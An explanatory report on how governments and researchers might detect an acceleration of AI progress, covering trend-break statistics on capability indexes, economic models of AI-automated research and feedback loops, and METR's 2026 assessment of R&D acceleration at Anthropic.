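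A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because c can be zero. Analysts therefore compare the two using the Akaike or Bayesian information criterion (AIC or BIC), which adds a penalty for each estimated number. The straight line has two such numbers and the bent line has four, counting the break date.

Counting the break date as one more number probably understates the effect of searching for it. If an analyst fixes the date in advance and nothing has changed, c will fall more than two standard errors from zero about 5% of the time. (A standard error is the typical size of the error in an estimate.) Ten independent tests would produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time. Neighbouring break dates share most of their data, so searching ten of them would produce false alarms less often than that, but the threshold still has to rise to roughly three standard errors. Analysts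 can set it more exactly by simulating many series with no break, running the whole search on each, and recording how large a bend appears by chance.

### How long detection would take

To illustrate how long a government might have to wait to detect a speedup, suppose a capability index rises 15 points a year, 8 record-setting models appear each year, and their scores scatter around the trend by 2 points. These round numbers are similar to the real figures. In Epoch AI's data, 13 reasoning models set records on the ECI in the 21 months to June 2026, or about 7.5 a year. Their scatter around the trend works out at about 1.2 points, so 2 points is a cautious assumption.

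If the releases are evenly spaced, the standard error of the new slope is about

scatter × √12 / (years × √models).

After six months, analysts have four new models, and the standard error is 2 × 3.46 / (0.5 × 2), or 6.9 points a year. It falls to 2.4 after a year and 1.3 after eighteen months, because there are more models over a longer period. The table shows the extra growth from each speedup divided by these standard errors.

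| Speedup | Extra points a year | Standard errors after 6 months | After 12 months | After 18 months | Time to reach 3 standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 4.5 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 17 months |
| 1.4x | 6.1 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 14 months |
| 2x | 15 | 2.2 | 6.1 | 11 | 7 months |

Even at the times in the last column, a test with a threshold of three standard errors would miss the speedup in about half of cases, because noise is as likely to lower the estimate as to raise it.

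The formula treats the old rate as known exactly. If analysts estimated it from 13 models over 21 months with the same scatter, its standard error would be about 1.1 points a year. Including that error, a 1.3x speedup would put the new rate 2.6 standard errors above the old one after eighteen months, instead of 3.4.

The formula also assumes that releases are independent, but OpenAI made 10 of the 13 record-setters, and some, such as o3 and o3-pro, are versions of the same model. If eight releases contain only as much independent information as four, every standard error grows by a factor of 1.4. After a year, a 1.3x speedup would then differ from no speedup by only 1.3 standard errors.

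The formula makes detection look harder than it is because it lets the new line start at any height. Fitting a bent line, which has to continue from where the old one ended, would halve the standard error if analysts knew the old line and the break date exactly. In practice they have to estimate both, and a bent line can give misleading results if scores jump at the break.

### A detection test on simulated data

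In their *Rosetta Stone* paper, Ho and colleagues tested whether their index could reveal a speedup. They simulated models whose capability rose at a steady rate and then accelerated, turned those capabilities into benchmark scores, and searched the results for a break in the trend. They flagged a speedup when the slope after the break exceeded the slope before it by a set ratio.

With moderate noise, the test detected a 2x acceleration within two to three months if all models accelerated. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Accelerations of 4x or 8x made surprisingly little difference to detection time.

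Detection in two to three months is much faster than the formula suggests. With eight record-setters a year, a doubling of the pace would differ from no change by less than one standard error after three months. One reason is that the simulated models were numerous (60 a year in the paper's example) and lay close to a single trend, while most real models score well below the frontier. Another is that a slope can exceed a set ratio by chance, without being statistically significant.

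When Ho and colleagues simulated data with no acceleration, the test raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. If a real doubling had a 10% chance of happening during the period a government monitors, and the test always detected it, fewer than one alarm in four would be real at the average false-alarm rate. Ho and colleagues recommend using the test to decide what to investigate further, which seems right.

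### From faster capability to faster algorithms

A break in the index shows that capability is rising faster, but not how much faster algorithms are improving. If capability rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, the earlier example, with compute growing 5x a year and efficiency 3x, gives a way to convert the change in the index's slope into a change in the rate of algorithmic improvement.

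Effective compute grows 15x a year in that example. Doubling the rate of capability growth means squaring this, to 225x a year. If compute still grows 5x a year, efficiency has to grow 225 / 5 = 45x. On a logarithmic scale, that is ln 45 / ln 3, or about 3.5 times the old rate. The factor is much more than two because algorithms supplied only 41% of the original growth.

In general, if algorithms account for a share p of the logarithmic growth, speeding up capability by a factor s requires the algorithmic rate to rise by a factor of

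1 + (s − 1) / p.

A 1.3x speedup would require algorithmic efficiency to grow 6.8x a year, about 1.7 times the old logarithmic rate. The required increase also depends on how fast efficiency was growing before. Anson Ho gave an 80% range of 2x to 50x a year in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Doubling the capability rate would require the logarithmic rate of efficiency growth to rise by a factor of 4.3 at the low end of that range and 2.4 at the high end.

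The same equation shows why a speedup in algorithms is hard to detect. In the earlier example, where efficiency growth jumps from 3x to 9x a year, capability would improve only 1.4x as fast as before. According to the table, a speedup of that size would take about 14 months to reach three standard errors. If compute growth fell to 1.7x a year at the same time, effective compute would still grow 15x a year, and the index would show no speedup.

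METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, defined acceleration in terms of effective compute in a pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025). It asked forecasters how likely a "3X acceleration" was in some two-year period before 2029. In the worked example, tripling the rate of capability progress without faster compute growth would require efficiency to grow 675x a year. METR saw signs that some participants had understood the definition differently.

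### The acceleration of 2024

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI applied the bent-line test to the ECI. Of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 set records. Epoch AI tried 5,000 break dates, and 8 April 2024 fit best. Before that date, the index rose 8.3 points per year. Afterward it rose 15.5 points per year, an increase of about 85%, which Epoch AI's summary rounds to 90%.

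The bent line scored better than the straight one on both information criteria, with AIC falling from 48.8 to 43.6 and BIC from 50.4 to 47.0. When the analysts resampled the data, the bent line scored better about 90% of the time on AIC and 80% on BIC. Resampling measures how stable the result is, but not how often the same search would find a bend in a series without one. The 90% interval is 1.3x to 3.1x for the speedup and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. The evidence for a speedup is therefore fairly good, but its size and date are uncertain.

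Ho and colleagues also found a break in April 2024, with a speedup of 1.95x. This only weakly confirms the ECI result, because the ECI uses their method and much of the same data. Their threshold for raising an alarm was 2x, so this speedup, the clearest in the record, fell just short.

At the earlier rate of about 10 ECI points for ten times more compute, effective compute would have grown about 7x a year before the break and 35x a year after it. If training compute grew 5x a year throughout, algorithmic efficiency growth rose from about 1.4x to 7x a year. This rough conversion counts all the extra compute used for reinforcement learning and longer reasoning as algorithmic gains.

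Another public measure is METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model completes half the time. Estimates of how much its growth has sped up depend on how analysts fit the curve. METR originally found that horizons doubled every seven months, and its researchers identified a possible shift to four months in 2024, which is 1.75 times as fast. Epoch AI puts the break in October 2024 and the new rate at 1.4 times the old one. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, compares growth of 10x a year with about 3x before 2024, which is 2.1 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. Another post, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, also finds that the Bayesian information criterion favours a bend in the trend.

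### A jump, a faster trend, or both

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, five months after the break in the ECI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight curves on four measures of capability. The curves included a single straight line, a bent line, several smooth curves that steepen over time, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. Epoch AI fitted each curve to data up to a certain date, predicted scores for the next six months, and repeated this with later dates.

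Separate lines predicted best on three of the four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. Reasoning models jumped once and then followed a trend two to three times as steep. Several of the smooth curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

The jump may explain the April date. In Epoch AI's later fit, record-setting reasoning models started about 4.7 points above the non-reasoning trend in September 2024 and improved by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Extended backwards, the steeper line meets the older one in about February 2024. An analyst who assumes the two lines join will therefore place the break well before the first reasoning model appeared.

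A one-off gain can also look like lasting acceleration at first. If an index that steadily rises 15 points a year also jumps once by 5 points, it gains 12.5 points over the six months that include the jump, a rate of 25 a year. Over two years it gains 35 points, or 17.5 a year. The apparent speedup shrinks from 1.7x to 1.2x, although the underlying rate never changed. The steeper trend has continued through two years of data after September 2024, so a one-off jump alone is unlikely to explain it.

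The steeper trend could still be temporary. Popst, a forum commenter, argues that developers have been scaling up expensive methods from very low starting levels. The post on METR's horizons likewise predicts slower progress in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. On this view, much of the acceleration came from a kind of compute that grew quickly because developers had barely used it before. The ECI had not slowed by mid-2026, but without figures for reinforcement learning compute, outsiders can't tell how much more it can grow.

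Popst also points out that the speedup came at least 18 months before AI coding tools could have helped researchers much. That is a good reason not to attribute the speedup to AI R&D automation, however much of it came from compute rather than better methods.

The speedup may also be narrower than the indexes suggest. Epoch AI found no acceleration on its fourth measure, WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change in trend would be hard to detect. But the three measures that did accelerate concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works well.

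### Signs of a second speedup

The ECI frontier has followed a straight line since September 2024. Epoch AI's trend predicted that a model setting a new record in early September 2026 would score 165.3, with a 90% interval from 162.0 to 170.8. GPT-6 Astra scored 166.

A score that fits the trend doesn't rule out a recent change. If the rate had doubled immediately after Claude Fable 5 set a record in June 2026, the new trend would not have left the prediction interval until mid-November. A 1.3x speedup would have taken about three years to leave it, if the interval kept widening at the same pace. Analysts can detect smaller changes by fitting a new slope to several models than by waiting for one surprising score.

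A single result can create a strong impression of acceleration. METR estimated a 12-hour time horizon for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. According to *Understanding AI*, an online publication, this result did a lot to persuade people that progress was accelerating.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd writes that Claude Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own capability index, but was on trend once outsiders converted its score to the ECI scale. A reader replied that both charts used the same Anthropic scores, and that the conversion allowed comparison with OpenAI's and Google's models. Anthropic had been behind on the ECI, so its catching up could be mistaken for faster progress across the field.

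Todd considers four explanations for Mythos: chance or catching up, an unusually large increase in training compute, more general skills, and AI tools that make researchers much more productive. He finds the first two most plausible. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which is indirect evidence of a larger model and therefore more compute.

### Benchmarks and indexes that change

Analysts can miss a speedup if models reach the top of a test. The longest task in METR's set takes a person 30 hours, while Todd extrapolated a horizon of about 40 hours for Mythos. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as less reliable, according to the website Globaïa. Time horizons are therefore least informative for the newest models, which matter most for detecting a recent speedup.

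An index that combines many tests can keep rising if harder tests are added, but new tests provide few useful results at first. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests, because most models scored close to zero. As better models arrive, the difficulty estimates change, and the capability scores that depend on them can change too.

Developers could also create a false speedup by tuning models more heavily to popular tests. To check this, Ho and colleagues compared models' performance on benchmarks that developers report and benchmarks they don't. Models did better on the reported ones by 0.12 capability units, or less than three months of frontier progress, and the difference was not statistically significant. So there is little evidence that tuning explains the 2024 acceleration.

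Over a short period, revisions to an index can affect measured growth as much as new models do. In Epoch AI's first analysis, the highest ECI score at the end of 2025 was 154.0, for Gemini 3 Pro. A later edition, which included GPT-5.2 Pro, put the highest score at 155.1. If an analyst takes the starting score from the old edition and the final score from the new one, a one-point difference like this adds about 2 points a year to growth measured over six months.

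On 4 November 2026, Epoch AI announced a larger change, moving the ECI to a Bayesian model, which combines the data with prior assumptions to estimate uncertainty better. METR's update of its time horizons added longer tasks, removed flawed ones, and produced an estimate of faster progress. Analysts can avoid false breaks in the trend by rescoring all the models with one version before looking for a change, and by checking whether the same break appears in the old version.

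### Discoveries as evidence

METR has also looked for acceleration outside benchmarks. For *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), it used AI agents to gather and analyse public records of security flaws, mathematical results and improvements to algorithms, looking for a change around January 2026. The researchers warn that mistakes probably remain despite their checks.

Reports of security flaws rose sharply. Developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. METR confirmed that AI had found 18 of those 39. Microsoft's 2026 total was on course to reach 2.5 times its 2025 total, although only 1.3% of its entries credited AI. People may simply have spent much more on looking for flaws. The number of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited grew far more slowly.

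Monthly preprints in combinatorics roughly doubled between January and July 2026. METR thinks mathematical discovery has probably accelerated, but it could not measure the value of the new work well. AI helped settle questions from established lists of open problems, including the Jacobian conjecture, but too few of the listed problems have been solved to establish a trend.

METR found no clear acceleration in any of the seven records of algorithms, which bear most directly on efficiency. One is the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. Training time fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5x a year. AI contributed five of the improvements, which account for a fairly small share of the total. The chess program Stockfish, tested on fixed hardware, has kept improving by about 50 rating points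 a year.

These results are evidence against a large public speedup in algorithms, but weaker evidence about frontier developers. Seven months of data after January 2026 could show only a large change, and some of the records are very sparse. For example, Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, has one major release a year. The nanoGPT contest uses small models, so it would miss methods that become useful only at large scale. METR thinks it quite plausible that AI companies are finding more efficient algorithms at an increasing rate without disclosing them.

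### The delay before release

Developers use new models internally before the public can test them. If this delay is constant, it only postpones detection. If a developer always released models three months after completing them, a doubling that takes seven months to detect in scores ordered by completion date would take ten months in scores ordered by release date.

A change in the delay between finishing and releasing models also alters the measured rate of progress. Suppose a developer used to release models two months after finishing them, and a year later waits five months. The public then sees only nine months of progress in twelve, so growth looks 25% slower than it is. A real speedup of 1.3x would appear in the index as a slight slowdown, to 0.98x. If the developer shortened the delay instead, outsiders could see a speedup that had not happened.

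In November 2026, METR judged that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. Globaïa reports that this estimate was higher than Anthropic's published figure mainly because METR's data included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

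## Economic models of research: why compute growth also produces better algorithms

Even if a government knew that algorithms were improving faster, the cause might still be more hardware. Researchers find better methods mostly by running experiments, which need chips. The usual decomposition counts only the compute used in the final training run as hardware's contribution, so when a company discovers a method by running thousands of tests on new chips, the gain is counted as algorithmic progress.

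In the worked example, training compute grows 5x a year, efficiency grows 3x, and algorithms account for 41% of the gain. Suppose research effort depends one-third on people and two-thirds on experiment compute, and both grow at the same pace. The one-third is borrowed from an estimate, cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, of researchers' pay as a share of model training costs. Two-thirds of the algorithmic share, or 27 percentage points, is then due to hardware, which raises hardware's share of the gain from 59% to 86%. Efficiency still grows 3x a year, but less of that growth would continue if the supply of chips stopped growing.

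### The research production function

Economists describe such links with a production function, an equation that relates the inputs of a process to its output. Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors begin their paper on recursive self-improvement with a standard model of innovation, published by the economist Charles Jones in 1995:

Ȧ = L^λ × A^(1−β).

A is algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ is how fast it is improving, and L is research labour. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of discovery, for instance because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β represents diminishing returns. When it is positive, a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower percentage growth in A, because researchers find the easy ideas first.

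To include AI and compute, the paper replaces L with a broader measure of research effort, R:

Ȧ = f(R, A), where R combines L, E and K × C^γ.

Here L counts only people, and E is experiment compute. K is the inference compute a developer uses to run AI researchers, and C is how capable those AI researchers are. The exponent γ sets how much a better AI researcher is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Older research on trading training compute for inference compute suggests a γ of 0.15 to 0.3, which makes one extra ECI point worth about as much as 16 to 35% more copies.

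Hardware therefore enters directly as E and K, and indirectly through C, because more training compute makes the AI researchers more capable. Cunningham and his co-authors work with elasticities, which measure the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. They don't specify how the inputs combine, because nobody understands well enough how AI systems and people differ as researchers.

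### The same AI labour, with and without a compute bottleneck

Predicting a speedup does require a specific formula for combining the inputs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use one that economists often apply to labour and machinery. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is

R = (½E^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

L now includes both human and AI researchers. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. When σ is above 1, extra labour can make up for missing compute, perhaps by designing smaller or better-chosen experiments. When σ is below 1, a shortage of compute limits how much extra researchers can contribute.

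Suppose experiment compute (E) and research labour (L) both start at 1, and AI then multiplies L while E stays fixed. With a σ of 0.5, ρ is −1, so a tenfold rise in labour gives an effort of 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8.

| Rise in research labour | Research effort with easy substitution (σ = 2.58) | Research effort with hard substitution (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.5x | 1.3x |
| 10x | 4.6x | 1.8x |
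| 100x | 35x | 1.98x |

If λ is 1, the rate of algorithmic improvement initially rises by the same factor as research effort. With a tenfold rise in labour and easy substitution, efficiency growth in the worked example would rise from 3x to about 160x a year, and capability would rise 2.5 times as fast as before. With hard substitution, efficiency growth would rise to 7.4x a year and capability would rise 1.3 times as fast as before. That smaller speedup could take 17 months to detect in public scores.

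With hard substitution, research effort can at most double, however many AI researchers the developer runs. Progress could then keep accelerating only if each discovery made later ones so much easier to find that the growth rate rose without more research effort. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers would then have been enough to set off an intelligence explosion.

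### Why past data cannot settle the question

Researchers and experiment compute have grown together. Staff numbers at leading developers rose 2x to 3x a year, and Cunningham et al. assume that experiment compute roughly tripled. In the formula above, tripling both inputs triples research effort whatever the value of σ. The historical record would therefore look almost the same whether labour and compute are easy or hard to substitute for each other, but the effect of AI multiplying labour alone would differ greatly between the two cases.

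Some analysts avoid the problem by counting only people. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* measures research effort by the number of human researchers in the field. If experiment compute produced part of the past gains, this method attributes that part to labour and will overestimate what additional AI labour can do.

Whitfill and Wu used prices to estimate σ, which measures how easily compute and researchers substitute for each other. Using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, they estimated a σ of 2.58, which means substitution is easy. At that value, if compute becomes half as expensive relative to wages, companies should buy about six times as much compute per researcher. If σ were 0.5, they should buy 1.4 times as much.

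They then tried a second version of the model, in which researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, rather than compute in general. Compute became much cheaper over the period, but frontier models grew so quickly that a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive. From the same data, they estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour is useless without more experiments.

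The two results differ by far more than their standard errors (0.66 and 0.42), so the difference comes more from the choice of model than from chance. Whitfill and Wu see arguments for both models. The data are better suited to the simpler one, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the regression should not have changed the result.

The compute data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report of how OpenAI divided its spending in 2024 to assume that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year. That assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments, which is one of the inputs whose effect they want to measure. It also conflicts with a later estimate, cited by Cunningham and his co-authors, that experiments took most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

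### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Cunningham and his co-authors ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It requires the product of three numbers, the strength of the feedback loop, to exceed 1:

- the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort,
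- the proportional rise in research effort for each extra ECI point, and
- the number of ECI points gained when efficiency grows by a factor of e (about 2.7).

The paper assumes that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so the ratio of their growth rates is 1. The last number, 6.5 points, comes from a regression of ECI scores on training compute. The loop then sustains itself if each ECI point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

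To estimate the actual rise, the paper compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. It assumes that AI gave researchers no clear benefit at the start and made them four times as productive by the end. Productivity therefore rises 9% per point, which gives a loop strength of 0.56. The loop would have to be about 1.8 times stronger to sustain itself.

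The fourfold figure comes from a survey of Anthropic's own staff and, according to the paper, is very likely too high. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that Anthropic's reported eightfold rise in merged code implies an uplift of more than 2x for individual researchers. An uplift of exactly 2x would give 4% per point.

Other reasonable inputs change the result in both directions.

| Assumption | Rise needed per ECI point | Estimated rise | Loop strength |
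|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's values | 15% | 9% | 0.56 |
| Efficiency grows 10x a year instead of 3x | 7% | 9% | 1.18 |
| ECI rises 4.3 points instead of 6.5 | 23% | 9% | 0.38 |
| Labour makes up a third of research effort | 15% | 3% | 0.19 |

The 10x rate is Anson Ho's best guess for all software progress, and using it reverses the paper's conclusion. The 4.3 points come from the Meta model families described earlier and may be the better guide, since the paper's regression mixes models built with different methods. The last row reflects that making researchers four times as productive doesn't make their experiments run faster.

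The 9% is also an average over 16 points. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last nine points, the loop would already have reached the threshold. Cunningham and his co-authors think the effect is probably growing. In a METR note (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Naam (2026) is more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* He claims that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which implies a current strength of 0.1 to 0.2. The last row of the table falls in that range, so how far experiment compute limits research could explain much of the gap between him and the paper.

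Naam assumes that diminishing returns will persist unless a major conceptual breakthrough occurs, and that current records of AI research work are a fair guide to its value. He relies partly on OpenAI's internal data, which show that the company's models succeeded without help only 86% of the time on research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. This is good evidence that AI cannot yet run a long research project alone, but weaker evidence about the strength of the loop, since an AI system that needs frequent help can still make its users much more productive.

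METR's tests of AI agents on the nanoGPT speedrun give some support to his view of diminishing returns. According to the Cunningham paper, the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% speedup, and their returns fell much more slowly.

Tadepalli's result falls between the two outcomes. In his model, acceleration sustains itself only if AI keeps taking over more research tasks and doing more work per unit of inference compute, with a return above 1 on each kind of progress. He estimates a return of 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). Acceleration sustains itself in 49% of his simulations, ranging from 0% of those with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress to 85% of those with the fastest fifth. However, his model leaves out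 experiment compute, so 49% is probably too high if labour cannot easily replace that compute.

Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the time per round of the feedback loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. A developer that needs months to train each new model would have to shorten that step drastically.

### A weak loop can still speed up progress

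A loop with a strength below 1 can still make progress much faster. If its strength is s, each improvement in algorithms leads to s further improvements, then s² more, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − s). Growth in training compute adds to this by making AI researchers more capable. If people and compute in the worked example keep growing at their old rates, the logarithmic growth of efficiency eventually settles at

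(ln 3 + s × ln 5) / (1 − s) per year.

With the paper's s of 0.56, capability would eventually rise about 2.3 times as fast as it would without feedback. With Naam's range, it would rise 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast. A government could therefore face a large acceleration even if the conditions for a self-sustaining one were never met.

The Cunningham paper and Naam's post both date from September 2026, before METR's November report on Anthropic. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the company's recent acceleration, according to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, while critics mentioned in *Iron Makes Iron* point to Anthropic's fast-growing spending on compute. If the pace doubled and AI caused most of the increase, that would be hard to reconcile with Naam's range, but it would not show that the loop had become self-sustaining.

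### What a monitor would need to fit the model

Public data don't provide values for most of the terms in the production function. To estimate them, a monitor would need a developer to report the following figures repeatedly.

| Quantity | What it would establish |
|---|---|
| Compute needed for a fixed result, tested at several scales | Growth of algorithmic efficiency |
| Number of researchers and engineers, and their pay | Growth and cost share of human labour |
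| Experiment compute and its cost | Growth and cost share of experiments |
| Inference compute spent on research and its cost | Growth and cost share of AI labour |
| Training compute and capability of each new model | How much capability rises with effective compute |
| Research output with AI systems of different capability | How much better AI raises research effort |

Costs matter because a company that spends efficiently will put more money into the inputs that contribute most. Under that assumption, the effect of capability on research effort equals γ times the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. With a γ of 0.3, the loop would reach the paper's 15% threshold when that share passed about half. With a γ of 0.15, even spending the whole budget on AI researchers would fall slightly short. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used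 for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, but it gave no starting level, so the share could have risen from 0.1% to 10% or from 0.5% to 50%.

None of these totals would reveal σ if labour and experiment compute kept growing together. The most reliable way to estimate σ would be for a developer to give randomly chosen teams more staff or more compute, though the paper acknowledges that this would be expensive. It suggests a cheaper option, which is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But in the example above, doubling the researchers multiplies effort by 1.5 with easy substitution and by 1.3 with hard substitution, a difference managers could hardly judge. Asking about ten times the researchers would separate the two cases much better, because effort would be multiplied by 4.6 with easy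 substitution and by 1.8 with hard substitution.

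## Evidence from inside a developer: METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic

Most of the figures needed to estimate a research production function exist only inside AI companies. METR staff examined many of them at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, and on 5 November they published their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. They asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speedup came from AI, and whether anything was likely to prevent further speedup.

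### What METR saw and what it could publish

The team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews with key staff and met frequently with two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the speed of AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's list of the data it received. The right-hand column below shows how a monitor could use each kind of data.

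| Internal data | What the data can help to establish |
|---|---|
| Scores of unreleased models, and what AI agents spent on the test tasks | Capability growth before the public can see it |
| Training compute in many areas of model development | Whether larger training runs explain the growth |
| Past efficiency of algorithms, data and chips | How much came from better methods |
| Headcount, and which staff made which advances | What human researchers contributed |
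| Spending on AI agents over time | Growth in AI labour |
| Staff surveys, lines of code and merged changes | How much faster staff work, though only roughly |

The interviews left out particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld a small amount of data from METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR worked from records and neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety before METR reached a conclusion about it.

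METR controlled its own methods and conclusions and took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise the redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could disclose only that Anthropic had used this right, and whether the findings depended on what it removed. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Those estimates could separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute at a leading developer, but the public cannot see them.

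### The size of the speedup

METR's main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

METR also based its overall judgement on interviews and on the evidence it could not publish. METR concludes that by October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Team members disagreed, but most accepted this estimate.

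The published ranges are easy to confuse because they cover different kinds of uncertainty.

| Estimate | Result | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| AECI growth, main analysis | 1.9x (1.5x to 2.8x) | Uncertainty in each model's score |
| AECI growth, other analyses | 1.1x to 2.9x | How the analysts model the benchmarks |
| AECI growth with other developers' models included | 1.4x | Which models enter the calculation |
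| METR's overall judgement | about 2x (1.3x or 3x would be no surprise) | All the evidence METR saw |

The wide range in the second row comes from assumptions about how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed. Suppose a model solves every task easier than its capability, and three successive improvements raise its score from 50% to 75%, 90% and 95%. If task difficulties follow a normal distribution, the last gain in capability is 54% as large as the first. If they follow a logistic distribution, which has more tasks at the extremes, it is 68% as large. Recent progress therefore looks about 26% faster relative to early progress under the logistic assumption than under the normal one, even though the scores are the same.

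The problem grows as models approach the maximum score on a benchmark, as they increasingly do on Anthropic's. According to Brinsa, METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The 1.5x to 2.8x interval doesn't include the uncertainty about which assumptions are right, so METR's broader range of 1.3x to 3x is a better guide.

METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4x when it includes other developers' models. One is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities, which would make its later growth look faster than it was. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, so the scores might hide a real difference in progress.

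Forecasting AI Futures' earlier *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the opposite suspicion, that Anthropic may tune its models more heavily to its internal benchmarks than to the tests Epoch AI runs. This would create a false speedup only if the tuning increased over time.

A slow baseline period would also exaggerate the result. METR lists reasons why Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low. If the company's normal pace was 25% faster than its measured pace in the baseline period, the 1.9x speedup would fall to 1.5x. The rest of the measured speedup would be Anthropic returning to its normal pace or catching up with its competitors.

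The AECI also concentrates on tasks that computers or graders can check, and METR says the benefits for broader, less well-defined work are uncertain. Someone who can run an experiment faster still has to choose a useful one, and a test with clear answers gives little information about that choice. METR therefore limits its estimate to well-specified tasks. By doing so it answers the charge that it overstates the evidence, but the estimate doesn't show how much faster research itself has become.

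METR may also have underestimated the speedup. A German translation of its summary, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, gives three reasons: some growth rates had risen again recently, further automation could increase them, and the AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's effects outside the laboratory.

### Why unreleased models raised the estimate

Anthropic had already published lower estimates in its system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. It reported a speedup of at least 1.5x in the card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, and 1.7x in the card for Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

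Three of these models appear in the public report as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. METR also had data on a 2022 model that Anthropic never released.

To put released and unreleased models on the same timeline, METR could date each one by when most Anthropic employees gained access to it. If an analyst dated old models by their public release and new ones by internal access, the new ones would appear months too early relative to the old ones, making progress look faster than it was.

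The additional models matter because they extend the period after the change. Suppose Anthropic's scores rose at 1.7x the old pace for ten months, gaining as much as 17 months at the old pace would have produced. To average 1.9x over twelve months, they would need to gain the equivalent of 22.8 months. The last two months would then have to supply the remaining 5.8, a pace of 2.9x. A fitted line does not average the data in exactly this way, but a few strong models at the end of a short series can raise its slope considerably.

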